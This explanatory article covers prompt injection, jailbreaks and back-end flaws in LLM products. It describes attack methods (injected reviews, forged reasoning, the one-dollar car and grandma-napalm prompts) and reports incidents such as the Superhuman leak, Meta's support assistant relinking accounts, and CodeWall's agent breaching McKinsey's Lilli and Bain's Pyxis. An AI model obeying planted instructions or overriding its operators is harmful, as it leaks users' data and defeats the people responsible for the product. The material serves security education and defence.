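# Prompt injection and back-end security in products built on language models

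## The parts of an AI product and the attacks on each

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Businesses usually build a product around the model, such as a shopping assistant, an email summariser or a coding tool, in which ordinary software feeds text to the model and acts on its output. An attacker can target two parts of such a product, the conversation layer and the back end. The conversation layer is everything the model reads and writes: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved documents, the results of other programs and the model's replies. The back end is the conventional software and infrastructure around the model: databases, programming interfaces, login systems, storage and the servers that run the model.

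The typical attack on the conversation layer is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in an attacker's text that conflict with those of the application or its user. Attacks on the back end exploit mistakes in code that web developers have been making and fixing for decades, such as an order page that shows a record to anyone who types its number. The two layers are hard to separate because a model's output often flows into the back end, so an attacker's message in a chat window can lead to a deleted account.

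### One request through a ticket assistant

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes attacks on TicketOracle, a small concert-ticket application built to be attacked. Its assistant answers questions about events and prices, and customers can leave reviews. Suppose the assistant can also look up a customer's order, as the assistants on many shopping sites can.

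When a customer asks what a Metallica concert costs and whether people enjoyed it, the application combines the question with other text before sending it to the model. It puts the system prompt before the question. This prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the customer usually doesn't see. The application also adds descriptions of the available tools and the earlier turns of the conversation. The hidden context is all the material the model receives that the user can't see, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any policy text the application retrieves.

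The model's first output is typically a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its parameters. Ordinary software then carries out the request. TicketOracle's only tool fetches whatever is at a given web address and returns the text, cut to a fixed length. Here it returns the event's price, venue, date and reviews. The application appends that result to the conversation and runs the model again on the full conversation. This time the model writes a reply, which the customer's browser displays.

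| Step | Who can write there | What the software takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Anyone who can open the chat | That the text comes from a customer with an ordinary question |
| System prompt | The developer | That the model will keep to it |
| Retrieved reviews | Anyone who can post a review | That stored text is only material for an answer |
| Tool call | The model, under the influence of everything above | That the tool and its parameters serve the customer's request |
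| Database and internal interfaces | The application's own code, and staff | That a request from the application's server is legitimate |
| Reply | The model | That the text is safe to display |

A person who posts a review may never use the assistant, but the review reaches the model in the same stream of text as the developer's rules. If the model then writes a tool call, the call doesn't record whose words led to it, so the server receives it as a request from its own application. In security, a sink is the point where software acts on a piece of text, for example by running it as a query or showing it as a web page. The ticket assistant's sinks are the tool that fetches addresses, the order database and the customer's browser.

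### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the model's input as a triple, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the collection of data segments, such as retrieved documents and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as content. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and puts the hostile text in u. In indirect prompt injection, someone else plants it in d for the product to read while working for an innocent user.

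OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains an example of direct prompt injection. A developer gives a car sales assistant a catalogue of permitted deals, and a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. In an indirect attack on TicketOracle, the attacker posts a concert review containing a fake policy update that allows the assistant to fetch a certain internal address. Days later, another customer asks about that concert. If the injection works, the assistant fetches the address on that customer's behalf without the customer noticing.

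Retrieved text can change a chatbot's behavior even when nobody intends an attack. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a case from June 2024 in which a developer's demonstration chatbot began answering as a witty gerbil. It had retrieved a page of software documentation containing a sample command that asked a model to play one.

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The standard example is a user who asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a bedtime story that a late grandmother used to tell. If the user sends this to a model with no system prompt, it is only a jailbreak because, as Damianakis and Psounis point out, there are no application or user instructions to override. The one-dollar car attack is not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the dealer's rules and safety training doesn't cover car prices.

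Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Many products put their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who gets around those rules has done both. Researchers also distinguish the two differently. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts attacks by the level at which the override happens. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction conflicts with a system instruction to be safe, and in an injection, a tool's response conflicts with the user's instruction. That scheme has no obvious place for the one-dollar car, where a user overrides a business rule. The definition by Damianakis and Psounis handles that case better and suits someone securing a product, because it classifies attacks by whose instructions they defeat.

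Willison argues that a jailbreak usually leads to an embarrassing screenshot, while the harm from an injection depends entirely on what the application can reach. An injection does no harm if it makes a translation tool talk like a pirate, but it does if it makes an email assistant forward sales figures to a stranger.

A model's output involves chance, so in both kinds of attack the same hostile text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal.

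### The order of authority that developers intend

Developers intend some of this text to carry more weight than the rest, and OpenAI ranks it explicitly. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's own system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that context can displace. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for itself, and its "developer message" is what most of the industry calls the system prompt.) Tool results, quoted passages and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority of their own. The assistant should treat any commands in them as information unless someone with authority has delegated some, as when a user asks it to follow the steps on a company wiki page. In OpenAI's example, an attacker has tampered with that page, and the assistant should stop and ask the user before switching off any security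 settings.

At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the ranking into a procedure. Start with the set of all possible replies, B₀. Go through the roles in order, system, developer, user, tool, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the i-th role's instructions allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the ticket seller's system prompt forbids discounts. A customer who asks for an answer in French gets one, because a reply can be in French without offering a discount. If the customer demands half price, no reply can satisfy both the seller and the customer, so the demand doesn't change the set of allowed replies.

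Other developers follow the same broad pattern, with some differences. Anthropic names three "principals" whose wishes its model Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and end users. Someone who posts a review is not a principal. Damianakis and Psounis report that vendors disagree about how much authority a model's own earlier turns should have. Tool descriptions usually rank with the developer's prompt, but the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, treats them as untrusted by default. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that a tool result keeps its low rank even where an interface delivers it inside a user message.

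A model has to work out whether a piece of text is plain information or implies a request before ranking the text can help. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an assistant retrieves under a system prompt forbidding it to share project details outside the organisation. The same email can be plain information in one conversation and imply a request to share those details in another.

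The model also has to learn the ranking in training, because no separate mechanism enforces it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed a lower-ranked request over a higher-ranked one. Guo and colleagues trained the small model GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind, which raised the share of cases in which it followed the higher-ranked instruction from 63.8% to 88.2% when human attackers adapted as they went. Roughly one attack in eight still succeeded after the training.

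### Access control and the confused deputy

Code in the back end controls who may do what. A login system establishes who someone is, and access control checks which records that person may use and which actions they may take. When the ticket assistant looks up an order, the server should compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer and return nothing if they differ.

If a product doesn't check that users own the records they request, its model can disclose other people's data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real shop chatbot that returned the email address and delivery details for an order to anyone who supplied its number. The order numbers followed a predictable six-digit pattern and the shop set no limit on requests, so an outsider could try them one after another. The two researchers class the questions as prompt injection. That label seems to understate the shop's responsibility,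 because looking up orders was the chatbot's job and the fault lay in the missing ownership check.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. TicketOracle's assistant is one by design. The product's administrative interface, which can list and delete users, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so outsiders can't reach it directly. But the assistant runs on the same machine and has a tool that will fetch any address, so an outsider can reach the interface by persuading the assistant to fetch an administrative address. This flaw has long been known in web security as server-side request forgery. The researchers tried the attack on seven models, with widely varying results.

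In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only limit the harm from a language model. His working rule is to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call.

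The forged request to the administrative interface is a model-mediated attack, which reaches a flaw in conventional software through the model's output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say that the model usually opens a new path to an existing flaw rather than creating one. They cite an earlier project that traced such paths through 11 frameworks for building on language models and found 20 vulnerabilities. Of these, 11 received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

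### How prompt injection got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. He asked it to translate English text into French, but the text included an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again when he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in which an application pastes a user's input into a database command and the input becomes part of the command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by fixing the command's structure before the input is added. Willison hoped for an equivalent for prompts, but by April 2023 he thought one might be impossible with current model designs.

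Members of the public were using the attack within days. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to make threats and repeat its own instructions.

In all these cases the attacker typed the hostile text directly to the model. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian summarise it as an instruction hidden in outside data that the model retrieves during normal work, which can lead to data theft or unauthorised calls to other software. Possible attackers therefore include anyone whose writing the product might read, as well as its users.

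### Who tests which layer

Application-security engineers and the penetration testers they hire usually test the back end. They read code, alter web requests by hand and compare what two accounts can see. Their findings are usually reproducible, because a flaw such as a missing ownership check affects every request. The conversation layer is more often tested by AI red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), the model's vendor and academics, who are skilled in wording and statistics. Guo and colleagues, for instance, used attacks from a human red-teaming campaign and others from a language model trained to write them.

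Web security and model safety specialists each apply the habits of their own field to the other's. David C has noticed that many colleagues with a background in web security assume prompt injection works like SQL injection. A tester who assumes this will look for a single fix, or try a few well-known phrases and move on when they fail. People from model safety can overlook attacks that contain no harmful wording. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block the napalm story but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. A specialist in wording is also unlikely to check whether the order lookup verifies that an order belongs to the user requesting it.

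Some failures belong to neither speciality. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a case from June in which hackers asked Meta's support assistant to link a new email address to somebody else's Instagram account, and it did. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, and he is right, because the attackers used no trick. Meta had let the chatbot carry out an account recovery from start to finish.

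The Superhuman leak of January 2026 shows a subtler gap. A hostile message in a user's inbox led the company's email assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages, including medical and financial ones, to the attacker's form. A model tester would have caught the assistant following a stranger's text, but the data got out because a browser rule allowed images to load from a Google address that also accepts and stores Google Forms submissions. A web tester reviewing that rule alone would have seen it as permission to show pictures.

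## Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

### SQL injection and the parameterised query

SQL is the language most applications use to query a database. Suppose the ticket seller's website has a form that looks up orders by email address, and the developer builds each query by pasting the visitor's input between two quotation marks. Someone who types an ordinary address gets the orders stored under it. Someone who types `nobody' OR 'a'='a` gets everybody's orders, because the database receives this command:

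`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'nobody' OR 'a'='a'`

The quotation mark after "nobody" closes the text value early, so the database parses what follows as part of the command. The added condition, that the letter a equals itself, is true for every row in the table.

A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?` and passes the visitor's input separately, as in a Java example in GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022). The database first parses the command as a comparison between the email column and a single value, then puts the input in place of the question mark. It searches for orders whose email is the entire string `nobody' OR 'a'='a`, and finds none.

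Passing the input as a parameter works for every possible input, including attacks nobody has invented yet. When the developer pastes the input into the command, the command's structure is parse(a + x + b), where x is the input and a and b are the developer's text on either side, so a well-chosen x can change the structure. With a parameter, the structure is parse(q), where q is the developer's command and doesn't contain x.

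Prepared statements don't cover every case. A placeholder can't stand for a table name, as TechTarget's *How to prevent SQL injection with prepared statements* explains, and a developer who pastes hostile input into the command before preparing it loses the protection. Developers can also restrict what the input may contain. OWASP, a community project that publishes web security guidance, gives the example in *CRV2 RevCodeSQLInjection* of a form that accepts an age only if it consists of digits and falls within a plausible range, so the input can't contain a command.

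### The same text in a model's context

If the attacker sends the same string to the ticket assistant, the quotation mark has no special effect, because English has no character that ends data and begins a command. The attacker can instead write a plain sentence in a concert review, asking for all customers' orders to appear in the answer, and this may be enough. If the attacker typed that sentence into the parameterised form, the database would only search for a customer with that text as an email address.

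Before the model runs, software splits the whole context into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "refund" gets the same embedding whether it appears in the seller's rules or in a stranger's review.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out what happens next. At each layer, the model updates its internal state at one position by taking a weighted sum over the positions it can see, a step called attention. Sorting the terms by who wrote the text gives

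new state = Σ (trusted positions) αⱼWhⱼ + Σ (untrusted positions) αⱼWhⱼ

where hⱼ is the state at position j, αⱼ is the weight given to that position, and W is a matrix that training has set. Both kinds of text pass through the same matrix, and the model adds the results together. From its final state it computes a probability for each possible next token. A tool call is a run of such tokens, so a stranger's review contributes to it by the same route as the developer's rules.

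Training changes W and the calculation that produces the weights, so it can reduce the influence of text that resembles known attacks. But if every review had a weight of zero, the assistant couldn't read reviews. Chat software puts special marker tokens around each role's text, but these are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has to learn how to handle them.

Pant and colleagues also put a number on how well anything could recover the source of a piece of text from the model's internal states. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

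P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of states and 1 if their states never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best classifier gets the source wrong 5% of the time. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, since both kinds of text contain words like "you" and "write". For deeper states, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap, so this formula alone doesn't rule out a model that separates the two perfectly. Their argument from training seems more persuasive. Training covers a finite set of examples, while an attacker can respell, encode or translate a request in endless ways, so good behaviour on the examples can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

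Even a perfect label on retrieved data wouldn't determine whether the model should follow instructions inside it. In OpenAI's example, the user wanted the assistant to follow the wiki steps, which are instructions inside retrieved data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a policy for such cases has to identify the new instructions in the data and then determine whether the model should follow them. The ticket seller's database needs no such policy because an email address is never supposed to be a command.

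### Does the comparison with SQL injection mislead?

In his December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. He accepts that the two are similar. When a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it, the system treats data as an instruction, as in SQL injection. But he argues that a database processes commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, while a language model only predicts the next token. Detectors, special training and data marking all try to "overlay" the distinction on a technology that lacks it, and he thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

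David C's alternative, the "inherently confusable deputy", emphasizes privileges. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and grant the right to use it. The program then acts with the requester's rights instead of its own. This works only when it is clear who made the request. When a model reads an email, a web page and a user's question and then writes one tool call, any of the three may have caused it. If a product can't tolerate the risk that remains after its developers have limited the harm, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

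*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as the latest example of an old kind of failure, in which a channel carries both control and data with no structural boundary between them.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Input overruns the memory that controls a program | Bounds checks and non-executable data memory |
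| SQL injection | Input becomes part of a database command | Parameterised queries |
| Cross-site scripting | Input becomes part of a web page's code | Encoding the output and restricting where scripts may come from |
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text shares a token sequence with instructions | Nothing so far |

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the pattern back to early payphones. The phone network used a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line as a control signal. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the same tone, so callers could use it to phone for free. Phone companies stopped this by separating control signals from voices.

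Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match AI risks to older web flaws on four criteria: where hostile input enters, how the system processes it, which boundary it breaks and what results. They conclude that prompt injection is a modern form of classical injection, though they concede that it works through meaning rather than through syntax, as the older attacks do. They categorise it as "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks", which also allows for David C's alternative.

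MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses classifies prompt injection (*CWE-1427*) under command injection, although a note in the entry warns that indirect injection may have a different root cause. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), one team that discovered the attack early also called it "command injection" before Willison's term "prompt injection" caught on.

Both positions are correct about the cause, and they conflict less than they appear to. Singh and colleagues describe how a developer creates the vulnerability by joining trusted and untrusted text in one input. David C accepts that, but his own claim is about the system that reads the input. SQL's grammar lets a developer keep values separate from commands, and a model's context has no equivalent.

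It is still disputed whether the remedy for other injection flaws also works for prompt injection, and David C, who doubts that it does, has the better case. Grouping prompt injection with those flaws already encourages too much confidence. MITRE rates sanitising user input as a highly effective defence. That is reasonable in its first example, where the application expects two catalogue numbers and can reject anything else, but a product that reads emails or reviews has to accept ordinary sentences. Singh and colleagues write that StruQ, a defence modelled on parameterised queries, prevents untrusted input from modifying the model's execution logic. The StruQ paper says the defence is not yet fully secure, and one computer-optimised attack still succeeded against it more than half the time.

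Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that a model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw. This describes what happens after the model has followed the hostile text, so it fits either account of the cause. The attacks they chose to study also all involve a known type of web flaw. The CV attack needs no such flaw, since the recruiter's software works as designed and the harm is a bad score.

Their work shows that parameterised values, a long-standing defence against SQL injection, aren't enough when the model writes the whole query, because the attacker's text may already have shaped the command that contains the parameters.

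*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also bases its argument on consequences. Citing the Centre in support, it says that the effects of SQL injection usually stay within the database, while prompt injection can reach any tool the application offers. The difference is real but depends on what the developer has connected to the model. David C himself notes that SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code as the database server.

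### Marking the data

Some defences make untrusted text look different to help the model distinguish it from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three ways to do this. The simplest puts a symbol before and after a document and tells the model not to obey anything between the two symbols. An attacker who learns the symbol can write it into the document, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the document. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against relying on this method.

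The second method, datamarking, replaces the spaces between words with a marker, so a review reads "Great^show^but^terrible^parking". The third encodes the whole document, for example in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode. Weaker models make mistakes when decoding, and a poorly chosen code can help an attacker. If the application uses a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker can write gibberish that the application converts into a readable command.

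An application can also choose a new random marker for every request. If the marker is five characters drawn from a set of 64, an attacker has about one chance in a billion of guessing it. That makes the marker very hard to forge, but the model may still follow an instruction inside correctly marked text.

In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, datamarking cut the success rate of attacks from about half to roughly 3%, though every attack was a variation on a demand to print a keyword. Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why the method helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that markers inserted every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases. This suggests that the markers help more by garbling the attack than by showing the model where the data is, as intended.

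### Training a model to rank its sources

Instruction-hierarchy training changes how a model responds to the labels. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training them to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of ranks. The five-level scheme in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has ten pairs of levels for the model to learn.

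Guo and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, built exercises for such training. Each has a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the reply. A second model without safety guardrails fills the slot by drafting a message, testing it on the model in training, and revising it within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times, the program scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever a password comes up. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

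*When Context Gets Root* observes that replies in ordinary chat logs nearly always follow the system prompt, so a model trained only to imitate those logs also learns to trust that role. But such a model may learn what trusted text usually sounds like and pay less attention to its label.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a text can outweigh its role label in a model's internal states. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those states, on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. With correct labels, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no labels and 85% when they labelled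 the entire conversation as the user's message.

That case study used one small open model, but the researchers report the same pattern in others. They also tested its practical effect by forging reasoning that argued for a forbidden request in the style of the target model's own thinking. These forgeries succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 10% when the same arguments were rewritten in a different style. Ranking roles correctly gives little protection if an attacker can pass for a higher role by imitating its style.

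### Separate channels

Chen and colleagues designed StruQ to give a model two inputs, one for the developer's prompt and one for data, as a parameterised query does for a database. Ordinary code joins the two with reserved separator tokens and removes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. But the joined text still enters the model as one sequence, and the model learns from examples to ignore instructions in the data.

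*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the label into the embeddings. It divides each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), while instruction tokens stay as they are. The word "delete" in an email then differs from "delete" in the system prompt from the first layer onwards, and no wording can undo the rotation. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following examples, the altered models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than conventional models at separating instructions from data. On one injection benchmark, attack success fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The application sets the label with certainty, but the model's response to it still depends on learned probabilities.

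The theorem by Pant and colleagues doesn't cover designs that go further, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or attention that structurally blocks untrusted text from affecting decisions. But an assistant's decisions often should depend on what it reads. It can't book the cheaper of two concerts unless the listed prices affect its tool call. The theorem also doesn't cover designs that leave the model unchanged and use an external program to decide which tool calls to allow. In June 2026, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel still described the problem inside the model as unresolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

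The difference between a trained tendency and an enforced rule matters most to whoever has to vouch for the product. A reviewer can read a line of code to confirm that a query is parameterised, and the protection lasts until somebody changes that code. For prompt injection, MITRE advises running the same test several times and testing again whenever the model's weights change. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In figures from Anthropic that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks on the older model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

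## Testing the back end: databases, interfaces and servers

The chat window is only one of the ways outsiders can send requests to an AI product's servers. A conventional back-end assessment covers all of them and can begin without the model. The tester lists the interfaces outsiders can reach, checks who may use each one and for which records, and follows the input into the database. The tester then examines stored data, passwords and keys, third-party components, and the software that runs the model. A prompt-based test, which sends messages to the assistant and judges its replies, covers very little of this.

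### From the list of interfaces to the database

An endpoint is an address where a server accepts one kind of request, such as looking up an order. Testers find endpoints in published documentation and in the JavaScript code that a website sends to every visitor's browser. Error messages can reveal more. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz on a social network for AI agents, describes querying the site's database for tables that didn't exist and getting back hints about the real ones.

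For each endpoint, the tester sends a request without logging in, then logs in as one customer and asks for another customer's records. The second test looks for broken object-level authorisation, the missing ownership check that let the shop chatbot give out delivery details by order number.

The next check is how input enters database commands. Parameterised queries protect values but not the names of tables and columns. Suppose the ticket seller's search page sends its data as JSON, a format that pairs each value with a field name, such as "artist" with "Metallica". The server saves the search using the field name as a column name, so the command's structure is

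parse(a + k + b)

where k is the field name and a and b are again the developer's text. The server passes "Metallica" as a parameter, but whoever sends the request also chooses k, and a hostile field name can alter the structure just as an unprotected value can. A developer can prevent this by accepting only names from a fixed list of columns.

### The McKinsey Lilli case

This unusual form of SQL injection exposed Lilli, the internal AI platform that consultants at McKinsey use to search the firm's research, analyse documents and chat with a model. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, directed an AI agent to attack the platform without any login details. CodeWall gives its account in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

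The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, of which 22 required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database. Its developers had parameterised the values but joined the field names directly into the SQL. The agent noticed that database error messages repeated its field names word for word, which meant the names were reaching the SQL. It then made fifteen more attempts, learning more about the query from each error, until live data came back. According to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 of tokens.

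CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages stored in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The agent also found 3.68 million passages from the research documents that Lilli uses for its answers. It could read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with a missing ownership check.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March, and McKinsey issued its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) two days later.

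| Question | CodeWall | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a flaw? | Yes, an SQL injection that needed no login, among 27 findings | Yes, "a vulnerability" |
| What did the agent reach? | The whole production database | No evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party accessed client data or client confidential information |
| Could it change anything? | Yes, including the system prompts | No comment |
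| When did the repair come? | The day after the first email | Within hours |

Both accounts could be true. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Kiledjian (2026) points out that CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could have reached, while McKinsey describes what investigators found had been accessed. CodeWall published no screenshots or attack text, and it's unclear how many records the agent retrieved. Some of the figures may be row counts. For example, the 57,000 accounts outnumber the roughly 43,000 employees CodeWall gives for the firm, possibly because the table included people who had left.

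McKinsey's statement covers only client information, so it doesn't rule out access to employees' data. CodeWall says its agent saw at least one real employee identifier.

CodeWall also had a commercial reason to make the result sound large. Its post ends by inviting companies to become customers, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* says the hack also promoted the company. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the post before publication. McKinsey confirmed the flaw and its quick repair, so both are well established, but the only evidence for the scale of the exposure is CodeWall's own figures.

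Price argues that McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities counted as explicit authorisation for the test. Kiledjian replies that such a policy doesn't give outsiders blanket permission to go through a production database, and that nobody has confirmed whether Lilli was in its scope. Anyone planning a similar test should get a written list of permitted systems before starting.

### System prompts that an attacker could rewrite

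Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and the injection allowed writing to it as well as reading from it. One database command inside one web request could therefore have changed how Lilli answered every consultant. CodeWall doesn't report changing any prompts. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall counted 95 configurations, a category that includes model settings.

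The flaw was more than an ordinary data breach because an attacker could rewrite the system prompt and so control the conversation layer without prompt injection. An injection has to make the model follow text that ranks below the developer's instructions, whereas the model treats a rewritten system prompt as the developer's own. Training a model to prioritize the developer's instructions would make this attack more reliable, since the model would follow the attacker's version even when users objected.

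An attacker could have used this access to skew financial advice or remove the rules that protect confidential material. An attacker could also have tampered with the stored documents. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo notes that even editing the data that describes those documents can change what the model retrieves. D'Angelo, who co-founded Promptfoo, a company that sells tools for testing AI products, still classes the case as a conventional software failure.

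A prompt-based test of Lilli would have missed the open endpoints, the injection and the writable prompts. It might have shown that Lilli followed its rules and refused to reveal them in conversation, but that result would have held only until somebody edited the prompts in the database.

CodeWall claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some companies log database changes and keep old versions of their configuration. Testers can check this for a particular product by editing a prompt in a test copy and seeing whether anyone gets an alert. Even if they find no injection flaw, they should also check which database accounts can change prompts, because some accounts, such as the one behind a search page, don't need that permission.

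### Databases and files left open

An attacker doesn't need SQL injection if the database accepts queries from anyone. On 31 January 2026, Wiz's researchers found a database key in the JavaScript that the social network Moltbook sent to every visitor. Moltbook's database provider, Supabase, designs such keys to be public and relies on row-level security, a set of rules for which rows each requester may read or change. Moltbook hadn't set up those rules, so anyone with the key could access the whole database.

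Wiz found login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. The researchers could also edit posts on Moltbook, which thousands of AI agents read, and confirmed this by changing one. An attacker could have inserted prompt injections into posts from the site's best-known accounts. Testing one of those agents with prompts wouldn't have revealed that a stranger could rewrite other accounts' posts, though it might have shown that the agent obeyed hostile ones.

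Moltbook's maintainers needed four rounds of fixes over about three hours. The first protected the table of login tokens, but an hour later researchers at Wiz could still change posts. After the third round, they found another open table with 29,631 email addresses. Testing only the table in the original report would have missed these gaps.

Conversation logs need the same checks as the live database, because a chatbot could refuse every request for another customer's conversation while the transcripts were open to anyone who found the right address. Wharton's article describes three databases of Sears chatbot and telephone records that had no password. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, with 17.6 million files and more than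 144,000 chat logs. Nobody had confirmed any malicious access.

### Leaked passwords and login tokens

When testers find a key in public code, they have to work out what it allows. Moltbook's key would have been harmless with the right database rules, but a password exposed at the consulting firm Bain needed to stay secret. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* says that its agent took 18 minutes to find a username and password in the public JavaScript of Pyxis, which Bain uses to analyse consumer spending. After logging in, the agent found an endpoint that ran any SQL it received.

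That endpoint exposed 9,989 AI conversations and an activity log containing 36,869 login tokens. Each token was valid for a year, so someone who copied one could have impersonated an employee without the leaked password. Another endpoint allowed the agent to create accounts, which could have kept working after a password change. Bain replaced the password on 18 March, the day after CodeWall's report, and fixed the remaining flaws on 19 March. According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*, Bain disputes CodeWall's description of the scope and says that Pyxis holds no proprietary data.

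A prompt-based test of the Pyxis chatbot wouldn't have involved reading the page's code, where the password was.

### A compromised component

Products can also contain malicious code that their developers never wrote. LiteLLM is a package that lets an application call many language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that they used in their build process.

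FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, explains that one of the versions included a file that Python runs automatically. The theft could therefore begin even if the application never called LiteLLM.

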